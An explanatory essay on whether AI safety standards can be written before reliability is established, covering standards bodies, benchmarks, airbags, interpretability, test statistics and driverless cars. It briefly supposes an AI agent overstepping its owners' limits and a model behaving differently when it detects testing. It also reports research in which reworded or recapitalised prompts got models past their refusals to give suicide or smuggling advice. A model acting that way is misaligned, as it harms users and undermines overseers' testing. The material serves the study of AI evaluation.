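# Whether AI safety standards can be written for systems whose reliability is not established

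## Safety standards, reliability and what it means to establish it

A safety standard is a published set of requirements or methods meant to keep the risk from a product or activity acceptable. Standards exist for toys, electrical appliances, aircraft and food factories, and committees are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems make mistakes that their makers cannot fully predict, and nobody can confidently state a failure rate for many of these systems. People therefore disagree about whether a safety standard for such a system can be meaningful yet.

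According to the presupposition argument, a safety standard records what engineers already know about making a technology dependable, so the dependable technology has to come first. Nobody has shown that today's AI is dependable, and a standard written now would give it unwarranted credibility.

According to the necessity argument, people need standards most when a technology's reliability is poor or unknown, because that is when it is most likely to hurt them. Waiting for proof of reliability would leave people without rules during the most dangerous years.

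Both arguments turn on what a standard is and on what it takes to establish reliability. Neither notion is as simple as it looks.

### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

Committees outside government write most standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has more than 250 active technical committees, in which national standards bodies take part and vote. It runs its AI committee, SC 42, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standard-setting is more scattered in the United States. In *The ABC's of Standards Activities*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Breitenberg (2009) counted more than 600 American organisations with about 50,000 voluntary standards, though about 19 of those organisations wrote the vast majority.

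These committees work by consensus. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the US government's policy on standards, defines consensus as general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", and expects no single interest to dominate. The committee behind the main American toy standard has members from industry, government, universities and consumer groups, according to ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys*. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) reproduces the official ISO and IEC definition of a standard, including a note recommending that standards rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". People who think standards must follow proven technology can cite this note.

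A voluntary standard becomes binding only when someone with power over the maker adopts it. For example, ASTM International, a private body, wrote the toy standard ASTM F963, and the US Congress made it mandatory by law in 2008. According to *Toy Safety*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulation names the version in force, and every children's toy made after 20 April 2024 must meet the 2023 edition. The European Union links standards to law more loosely, by presuming that a maker who follows an officially recognised standard has met the law.

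Contracts can also make voluntary standards binding. OMB tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing as well as their rules, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, so a supplier who wants the contract has to comply. Private buyers can be just as strict. Breitenberg gives the example of health care, where purchasers worried about patients and lawsuits often insist on every applicable standard, and a manufacturer who ignores one loses the sale. AI standards can become binding in the same ways. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, describes them as mostly voluntary until policymakers refer to them in regulation.

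### Checking that a product conforms

In conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks whether a product meets a standard. The first step is to gather evidence. A laboratory can test samples, an inspector can examine a product or a building and apply professional judgement, and an auditor can go through a company's records. Someone must then formally state that the product meets the standard. If the maker does so, the statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity; if an independent body does, it is a certification.

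Carnahan and Phelps associate the maker's own declaration with cases where non-conformity would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, outside testing suits cases where the risks of non-compliance are high. Toy certification combines the two: for products aimed at children of 12 or under, a laboratory accepted by the CPSC carries out most of the tests, and the manufacturer or importer then issues the certificate. Checking that a toy is clean and free from infestation doesn't require a laboratory, since anyone can do it by eye.

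Surveillance and accreditation provide further checks. In surveillance, the certifier follows up after certification, sometimes by buying certified products in shops and testing them again. In accreditation, another body examines the competence of the laboratories and certifiers.

A product can conform to a standard and still be unsafe, because the standard may set the wrong requirements. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical safety of the cord but leaves out the heating element. A pot could pass every test and still give its owner a shock. The risk is false assurance, where a certificate gives people more confidence than the evidence justifies. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reprints an anecdote in which an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still consider the DC-10 airliner's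 baggage door safe. He replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," although the door had failed in an accident over Windsor, Ontario, and again in a later one near Paris.

### Design, performance, test-method and process standards

The value of a certificate depends a good deal on the kind of standard behind it. A design standard specifies how the maker must build the product. If it requires a copper water pipe of a given gauge and diameter, a steel pipe does not conform, however well it holds water.

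A performance standard states the result the product must achieve in a stated test and leaves the design open. For the same pipe, it would give the pressure the pipe must withstand, and the maker could use any material that passed. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, mainly because they leave room for better designs. Breitenberg points out that they are harder to write and check, because measuring a pipe's diameter is easier than showing that the pipe will perform.

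A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, but not necessarily what result is good enough. For example, buyers can compare the R-values of two rolls of home insulation because both makers followed the same test procedure, and they can decide for themselves how much insulation their loft needs. Every performance standard relies on a test method, either in the same document or in another. The toy standard puts its requirements and test methods in separate chapters. It requires small toy parts that swell in water, which a child might swallow, to pass completely through a 2-millimetre hole under a force of 20 newtons. Without the specified hole and force, the requirement would state the aim of preventing swollen toys from blocking a child's gut but give no way to test whether a toy meets it.

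A process standard governs how an organisation develops, manages or documents its work. For example, an auditor who certifies a jam factory against ISO 22000, a standard for food businesses, checks the factory's system for managing food safety but does not test individual jars of jam.

Standards often mix these kinds, and the mix tends to change with how much people know. Leveson observed in 2003 that engineers working on new types of system mostly use process standards, because product standards are often inadequate there. Codes for established products draw on long experience, much of it from accidents, which a new technology lacks. AI standards have followed a similar course. The 2024 policy paper found that committees had started with terminology and then moved on to process and management standards, with much less available for measurement or product performance. Narayanan, Seymour and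 colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, attributed the slow start partly to the lack of an agreed definition of AI, which made it hard to agree on measures, and partly to the speed of change, which could soon make a standard for one type of system obsolete.

### Why reliability is not safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose white paper tells the DC-10 story, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) that the brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. If a system has no requirements, stated or assumed, nothing it does can count as a failure, and it makes no sense to ask how reliable it is.

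Leveson defines safety strictly, as the absence of accidents. Standards usually define it less strictly, as freedom from unacceptable risk, which is more workable because no test can show that an accident will never happen.

A system that rarely fails can still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a pressure tank. Strengthening the tank relative to the pressure it normally holds makes it go longer between failures, but when it does burst, it will burst at a higher pressure and may do more damage. If, to use invented numbers, thicker walls made bursts ten times rarer but each burst did twenty times the harm, the tank would be ten times more reliable by that count, but the expected harm over time would double.

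*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning, extends the example by leaving the tank's walls thin and adding a relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure climbs too high. The tank is no stronger, but the pressure never reaches the level at which a rupture would be devastating. The valve is a protective function, which is something separate from the main system, and usually simpler, that brings it to a safe state when things go wrong. *Safety* likewise advises engineers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and to put their main effort into what happens after it makes a mistake.

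The valve has its own limits, as an accident at an English chemical plant shows. The programmers of the plant's control computer had been told to make it respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so the flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. The relief valve then opened and discharged the contents into the atmosphere. In Leveson's account, no component failed. Better components would not have helped, because the fault lay in the instructions and in how the parts worked together.

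Systems are also commonly safe but unreliable. A machine that shuts down at the slightest sign of a problem is unreliable, but it may be very safe. Shutting down does not protect an aircraft in flight, however, so how far a system can be safe without being reliable depends on whether it has a safe state to fall back on.

### Three ways for reliability to be "not established"

Establishing a system's reliability means having enough evidence to justify relying on a stated failure rate. Some engineering standards also set maximum rates of dangerous failure for grades called safety integrity levels. The objection that the reliability of AI is "not established" can refer to three different situations.

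A system's failure rate can be known and still be too high. For example, a hospital might use AI to turn doctors' dictation into notes. Staff compare several thousand notes with the recordings and find that the software gets a drug dose wrong in one note out of 200, when the hospital could accept only one in 100,000. The failure rate is known because everyone agrees on what a mistake is and the sample comes from real use. The hospital might still use the software safely if a pharmacist checked each dose against the recording, as a separate safeguard like a relief valve.

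In another case, the rate is unknown but could be measured. An example is a delivery robot about to start work on a city's pavements. A collision with a pedestrian is a definite event, so the operator can count collisions per thousand kilometres on the streets where the robot will run. The rate is unknown only because the robot has not yet driven far enough. The textbook chapter warns that such trials are expensive, need close monitoring in case the product is dangerous, and often have to be long where rare situations matter. For very rare failures, the trial may need to be so long that nobody could carry it out, and the rate then stays unknown even though it is measurable in principle.

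Reliability is hardest to establish when no accepted method could measure the failure rate. One example is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, working as an agent with access to a company's computers. Researchers can stage situations and count how often the agent does serious damage by pursuing a task in a way its owners would have forbidden. These counts are informative, but no accepted method turns them into a failure rate for real use. Nobody knows all the situations the agent will meet or how often each will arise, so researchers cannot draw a representative sample. The model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real work, and reasonable people will disagree about which actions count as failures. The textbook chapter makes the broader point that machine-learned models have no meaningful specification of what they should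 do, and that sometimes we cannot say what a correct answer would be. Reliability needs a requirement and a set of conditions, and here both are partly unspecified. More testing of the same sort would not specify them, although someone may yet devise a method that does.

Whether a safety standard is possible may depend on the case. A committee could already write an ordinary performance standard for the dictation software, but the software would fail it. For the robot, the committee could specify the trial and the pass mark before anyone knew the result. For the agent, a performance standard could set a maximum failure rate, but there would be no test to check whether the agent met it. A committee could still set requirements for the agent's design, the safeguards around it and the way its developer works, but the two sides disagree about whether such a document should be called a safety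 standard.

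## The argument that safety standards presuppose reliable technology

People usually make the presupposition argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it needs. With its steps numbered, it runs:

1. A safety standard claims that whatever meets it is acceptably safe in use.
2. That claim is justified only if passing the standard's tests predicts how the product will behave afterwards.
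3. Such a prediction needs either a theory of how the product works or enough testing in conditions that represent real use.
4. Today's AI offers neither.
5. So nobody can yet write a safety standard for today's AI.

Whether testing alone could be enough is a statistical question that depends on how rare failures have to be. The argument's other steps depend on the claims made in standards and on how well people must understand a machine before they trust a test of it.

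### Why a crash test predicts and a benchmark may not

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in detail that AI breaks the link between passing a test and behaving well later. It starts with the crash test. If a car protects its occupants in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at any lower speed, because the laws of motion imply that a slower car has less energy to absorb.

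The same reasoning applies to drug doses, where a theory of how the body responds to a dose lets regulators extend a trial's result to doses outside the trial. In both examples, the test result supports a claim about untested conditions only when combined with a theory.

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, lacks the reliability that safety standards presuppose. A model forms its answers from billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of a request determine the answer. Engineers have no quantity they can reduce to be sure of lowering the danger, as they can with a vehicle's speed.

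A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, can then mislead badly. In the paper's example, an AI model for a children's toy can pass a benchmark just by detecting the word "help". Its score would not predict how it behaves in a conversation where that word is missing or means something else. The authors argue that keeping the questions secret does not solve the problem, because developers adjust their models repeatedly until one passes, and after enough attempts a model may pass by relying on accidental features of the test.

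In the December 2025 version of their paper, Stanovsky and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They put each request to 11 models in 20 slightly different ways and had another model judge the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score was at least 5 percentage points (eight of the 160 requests) higher under the best phrasing than under the worst, and for Mixtral 8x7B the gap reached 20 points. Sometimes changing lower case to upper case was enough to turn a refusal into advice on suicide or drug smuggling.

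The models were fairly small, with 70 billion parameters at most, so the figures are weak evidence of how steady the best models of late 2026 are. A standard could catch this particular weakness by requiring 20 phrasings of every request and counting only the worst score. Stanovsky and colleagues could fairly answer that phrasing is only one of the things that might change a model's behaviour, and that without a theory nobody can list the others.

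Other researchers accept much of this criticism but draw a milder conclusion. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, calls for benchmarks to be scrutinised as closely as the models they measure. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, describe measurement of AI as "inherently unstable" but not useless, and want oversight bodies that notice when their own tests are losing accuracy. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score, which can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A safety standard needs a score that can certify, so Koyejo's distinction supports benchmarks as guides to progress but gives little support to standards that rely on them.

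### What Stanovsky and colleagues would allow

The authors reject only one kind of test and propose regulation of their own, although the paper's title refers to the "false promise of AI regulation". They sort uses of AI into two tiers. Where a malfunction would be too grave, as in medical devices or border control, they would forbid autonomous AI and require a human operator to oversee each decision and take responsibility for it, however well the model scored on any benchmark. The December version adds audits of the system in real use. Where society can accept the risk, as in games and spam filters, they would require warning labels like those on cigarettes and let users decide whether to use the system.

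They argue that, given current techniques, it is scientifically impossible to assure before deployment that a model will behave safely. They don't claim that procedural rules are impossible, and complain that many already exist while the testing stays vague. On their reading, the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the ethics standards of the engineering body IEEE all set procedures without specifying a scientific measurement that would show a model to be safe.

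The proposal adds no safety if the doctor approves every suggestion, and the paper itself warns against overseers who become a "rubber stamp". Somebody therefore has to show that the doctor and the model together make few enough mistakes, which again means predicting performance from a test. This prediction may be easier, because a hospital could plant known errors among the model's suggestions and count how many the doctors catch, without any theory of how the model works. But the planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, and nobody can be sure in advance what those will look like.

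### Standards that promise less than safety

The first premise, that a safety standard is a claim that whatever meets it is acceptably safe, does not apply to a large share of what standards committees produce. By July 2026 the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet. One of the main standards defines AI concepts and terms, and another gives a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. A product could follow both and still be dangerous. Test-method standards are not claims of safety either, and a process standard is a claim only about how a developer works.

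Standards for finished products also often guarantee less than the premise implies. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) describes the agency's vehicle safety standards as minimum performance requirements that protect the public against "unreasonable risk".

Someone who holds the presupposition argument can reasonably answer that it concerns standards people will rely on for their safety, not terminology. The argument can also be extended to process standards, which are useful for safety only if developers who follow them tend to produce less dangerous systems. That prediction needs evidence too, but the evidence can be much weaker. To justify requiring developers to keep incident logs, a committee needs grounds for thinking that logs reduce harm, but it does not need to know how much harm remains. The argument is therefore strongest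 against performance standards whose pass mark represents acceptable risk.

### Requirements have to come before safety claims

Even a performance standard with a pass mark needs someone to say what counts as failing. David Manheim makes this point in a forum post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. A maker might, in his example, rate a metal rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. An engineer can test the rod against each rating, and it either stays within its limits or fails. Manheim argues that nobody has specified what language models must and must not do, or where people must not use them. Safety audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, check for known kinds of failure, but there is no agreed requirement to compare the results with. He concludes that checking a model's safety is "meaningless"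 until there is a standard.

Commenters on the post objected that this argument confuses being safe with being shown to be safe. One pointed out that a rod in a car is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, although using it without one would be foolish. Another observed that no standard defines a safe grizzly bear, yet people can talk sensibly about when a bear is dangerous. People also already share a good deal of understanding about what is unsafe. For example, almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed most life on Earth, without needing the term specified further.

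A third objection was that testing can provide evidence even without a written requirement. If skilled testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some reason to think the behaviour is hard to produce.

Manheim conceded that some things are safe despite our ignorance. He suggested a longer title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in a particular way without being able to say what being unsafe in that way would mean. The objections do not refute this narrower claim. The testers in the third objection met Manheim's condition informally, because they knew what dangerous behaviour they were looking for.

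Manheim's point is hard to reconcile with the presupposition argument, although the two can sound alike. According to the presupposition argument, people can write a standard only after they have shown that the technology is safe. Manheim thinks they can't show this until someone has set the requirements that a safe system must meet. He wants people to demand standards from AI companies now.

One commenter argued that standards for AI are both impossible and unnecessary, since other branches of engineering have drifted into failure despite having standards. Manheim replied that those failures show that standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. The commenter later agreed that a "baseline" standard would be useful, as long as companies did not use it to advertise their systems as safe.

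Koen Holtman described what happens when a committee sets requirements but its experts find no way to check whether a particular AI system meets them. He was then a member of JTC 21, the committee drafting standards in support of the EU AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation lists him as an independent AI safety researcher who previously worked as a systems architect in industrial research. He was answering someone who worried that nobody knows how to verify that a powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

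Holtman answered that a committee can decline to agree on a method for showing that a system is safe enough. If its experts accept no evidence-based method, the finished standard contains no way for that system to comply, though this is usually left implicit. Where the law requires compliance before sale, the maker cannot sell the system. Holtman thought wildly unpredictable technology was the easiest case for a committee, because the experts soon agree that they cannot define a method.

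This exposes a gap between the fourth step of the argument and its conclusion. If no current AI system can comply with a standard, then none can be a counterexample to the claim that every compliant system is acceptably safe. The premises support the conclusion that nobody could justifiably certify today's AI under a standard of this type, but they do not show that nobody could write one. Such a standard would still contribute to safety if it kept a product off the market.

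This reassurance has limits. In Holtman's easy case, everyone can see that the technology is unpredictable. Experts are likely to disagree about a system that works well nearly all the time but on rare occasions fails badly, and companies with products to sell may have seats on the committee. A standard that nobody can meet also has force only where the law or a customer requires it. Holtman noted that the AI Act gives makers other legal routes to market, though he added that these do not let them avoid expert scrutiny altogether.

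### Airbags that passed the crash test

Passing a test has not always predicted safety even for cars, the technology that Stanovsky and colleagues present as testable. From the late 1980s, a US standard required cars to protect people in the front seats without any action on their part, and most makers came to use airbags. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), this requirement was a performance standard. When a car hit a barrier at speeds of up to 30 mph (48 km/h), readings from instruments in the test dummies had to stay below set limits for head and chest injuries, both with and without seat belts.

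Airbags in cars that met this standard then killed people in crashes that should not have seriously injured them. Investigators confirmed the first such death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. The airbags had to inflate extremely fast to be ready in time, and one could strike a person at up to 150 mph, according to a book chapter from Science Serving Society. The bag cushioned an adult sitting well back, but it hit with full force when it inflated against an unbelted child thrown against the dashboard by hard braking, a baby in a rear-facing seat, or a short driver close to the wheel.

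The table combines NHTSA's 1997 figures on the deaths with those in its later rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), and its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008).

| Deaths confirmed by | Children | Drivers | Adult passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1997 | 38 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| 1 April 2000 | 92 | 60 | 6 | 158 |
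| 1 January 2008 | 180 | 91 | 13 | 284 |

Most of these crashes happened at fairly low speed, and NHTSA concluded that the victims would probably have escaped death or serious injury if the airbag had not deployed. This is an exception to the rule that a car that is safe at one speed is safe at every lower speed. The rule holds for the energy of the crash, but an airbag adds energy of its own, and the danger depended on how close the person was to it. The test barely covered this because its only dummy represented a man of average size in an ordinary seating position.

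The 30 mph crash test could not distinguish a dangerous airbag from a gentler one. When carmakers blamed the test for the force of their airbags, Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, pointed out in *Statement of Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook* that nearly all the recent models the government had crash-tested with weakened airbags passed the same test with an unbelted male dummy.

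Engineers could have known better. The Science Serving Society chapter dates the understanding of the danger to the 1970s, and NHTSA's research had addressed it before the 1990s, so the example shows a test that did not use the available theory. Stanovsky and colleagues have a good answer to this. They argue that when a car or a drug causes harm, scientists can correct their causal theory and then the rules, and they never claim that car regulation is perfect. Airbags were corrected in this way. Investigators found the common factor, the 1997 rule made it easier for manufacturers to weaken their airbags, and the 2000 rule added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Cars of the 1998 model year had 66 per cent fewer airbag deaths per million registered vehicles than cars of the previous two years over a comparable period, partly because more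 parents had moved their children to the back seat. In 2008 NHTSA confirmed a single case.

By contrast, when a language model gives dangerous advice in response to an unusual phrasing, its developers can train it to refuse that phrasing but may not learn which other phrasings would have the same effect. Having a theory is therefore still an advantage, even given the airbag case. But the case does weaken the second premise if "predicts" means predicts for everyone who will use the product. On that reading, the American standard of the early 1990s was unjustified, yet NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 5,303 people by March 2000, more than 30 for every death it had confirmed they caused.

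The ratio of lives saved to deaths caused by airbags was much worse for passengers than the average. By February 1997, NHTSA credited airbags with saving 189 front-seat passengers and had identified 40 whom they had killed, 38 of them children. The standard was adequate if passing a test only has to predict better results overall, but a regulator would still have to ask who was bearing the risk.

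### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine provides further evidence against the idea that a test is worthless without a theory. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades while pharmacologists argued about how it works. Regulators can approve such a drug because a trial does not depend on knowing the mechanism. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, and if the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the difference. The result should hold for later patients if they resemble those in the trial.

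The third premise allows for this, because it asks for a theory *or* representative testing. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that regulation can work without a complete causal model and that approved drugs have side effects nobody has explained. Their historical example also favours testing. Thalidomide, sold as a remedy for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, and they describe it as a failure of regulation that lacked proper scientific measurement. They say the United States responded by demanding stricter trials and proof of safety and efficacy before approval, but manufacturers did not have to explain how their drugs worked.

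Their best reply is that drug trials rely on more theory than they appear to. A pill is the same chemical next year, and next year's patients have much the same livers and kidneys as this year's, so researchers have good biological reasons to expect a trial's results to hold for future patients. By contrast, a developer may update an AI model every few months, and its users keep finding new things to ask. Stanovsky and colleagues even argue that the lack of interpretability hinders representative sampling, because nobody can tell whether a sample covers the features of a request that matter without knowing which ones they are.

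The objection seems too strong as a general claim. If a hospital randomly selects recordings from a month of real dictation, it has a representative sample of that month's dictation, however its transcription software works. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can sample its future tasks.

### How much theory AI has

Formal verification replaces testing with a computer-generated proof that a model's output will stay within stated limits for every input in a given range. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that this cannot fill the gap left by testing, because verifying a neural network is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. For example, in a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 300 such units has 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of on and off, a number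 with more than 90 digits, and in the worst case an exact check may have to work through an enormous number of them.

A worst-case result does not rule out quick, useful answers in other cases. One common approach calculates limits that the output cannot cross, instead of the exact output. Suppose a network has two units that each receive the same number x, between 0 and 1, and its output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0. A quick method that ignores the connection between the units uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, so it places the output between −1 and 1. If the danger begins at 2, this proves the network safe almost instantly. With a threshold of 0.5 the result is inconclusive, even though the network is safe. The method never classifies a dangerous network as safe, and an engineer who gets no answer can try a slower method.

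In a model with billions of parameters, these errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer until the calculated limits are too wide to be useful. A more basic problem is that someone has to state the property to be proved in mathematical terms. This is easy for "the output stays below 2", but nobody knows how to do it for "gives no advice that would endanger a suicidal teenager". Faster computers would not solve this problem, which is another instance of Manheim's missing requirement.

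Researchers in interpretability try to supply the theory itself by working out what computations a model performs internally. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes recent progress as definite but modest. It also rejects the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 claim, made while lobbying against AI rules, that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

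*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jing Huang and colleagues. According to that paper's title, internal causal mechanisms "robustly predict" how language models behave on inputs unlike their training data. Stanovsky and colleagues say this kind of inference is missing, so the fourth premise is too sweeping if it means that AI has no predictive theory at all.

A safety standard would also need grounds for saying that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of supporting such claims credibly "largely unsolved", even for models whose parameters anyone can download. Some of the field's reported successes may be overstated. For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers had several language models rate up to 186 claims from interpretability papers against the methods behind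 them. The most lenient model judged that 34 per cent of the claims it rated went further than the method supported, and the strictest put the share at about two-thirds. The models agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact share is uncertain.

A standard on one well-defined hazard might not need a complete theory, and a rough one with a known margin of error could be enough. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows mathematically that some models have no explanation that is both very simple and almost perfectly accurate, so regulators cannot demand both. They can instead state how much error they will accept. Crash engineers similarly use models of the human body that are crude but good enough for the injuries they want to prevent. Interpretability researchers have yet to produce such a theory for the harms that people most fear from general-purpose models.

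## How much testing it takes to establish reliability

Without a theory of how a model works, the case for relying on it has to come from testing. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and the result of one use has no effect on the next. It gets through one use with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* uses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has watched *n* uses without a failure wants to know how large *p* could still be. Statisticians usually rule out any value that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

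(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This rules out only failure rates that would have produced, on average, about three or more failures in those trials.

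A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten that to about 340 years.

Any failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. After one failure the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester in the first example needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system much better than the standard requires, or a much longer test.

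### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Engineers did this arithmetic for ordinary software long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single computer until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure, and budgets rarely covered more than ten computers.

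Some hoped to fix faults as they appeared and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

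Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, that would happen about three times in a trillion, provided that the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. People make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Independence is also doubtful when one AI model checks another, since models with similar training may miss the same errors.

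Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes about 16 months. They thought few flight systems would qualify, and warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Many AI systems fit the exception better than a flight computer does. A hospital could replay a year of dictation through its transcription software in a night, but someone would have to check the notes.

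Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, then by their analysis it has about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours. Near-certainty about a long period of use therefore requires a much longer period of testing, or strong evidence of another kind.

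Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. However, Ashmore (2014) maintained in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He expected standards to leave the measurement out because it is not possible in every case, and worried that companies that merely followed a standard would then miss chances to reduce risk.

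These results apply to conventional software as well as AI. Airlines have flown passengers for decades in aircraft whose software could not have been shown by testing to fail at most once in a billion hours, and aviation authorities have standards for that software. If the presupposition argument required proof by testing at that level, it would rule out those standards too. Its supporters therefore have to argue that conventional software comes with other evidence of reliability, such as code that an engineer can read line by line, and that neural networks lack such evidence.

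### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safer than people. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that their death rate was 20 per cent lower would take billions of miles.

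Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the shorter distance. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but that is still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance at the average American rate, so even a record of no deaths would only just satisfy the rule.

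The evidence is much stronger for less rare events. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo about three. A fleet that truly averaged eight such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. Even an average of eight would be 86 per cent below the human figure, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

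The human baseline is easier to question. Waymo builds it from police reports and applies a 32 per cent correction for injury crashes that drivers never report. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than the baseline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays another criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters to someone deciding whether the driving software caused the reduction, but less to a pedestrian, who mainly needs there to be fewer crashes.

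A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

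The IIHS researchers could do this calculation only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish how many driverless miles they cover. They also had to estimate how many of the 736 reported incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and settled on 22 per cent. A reporting standard could remove much of this guesswork without setting a required level of safety.

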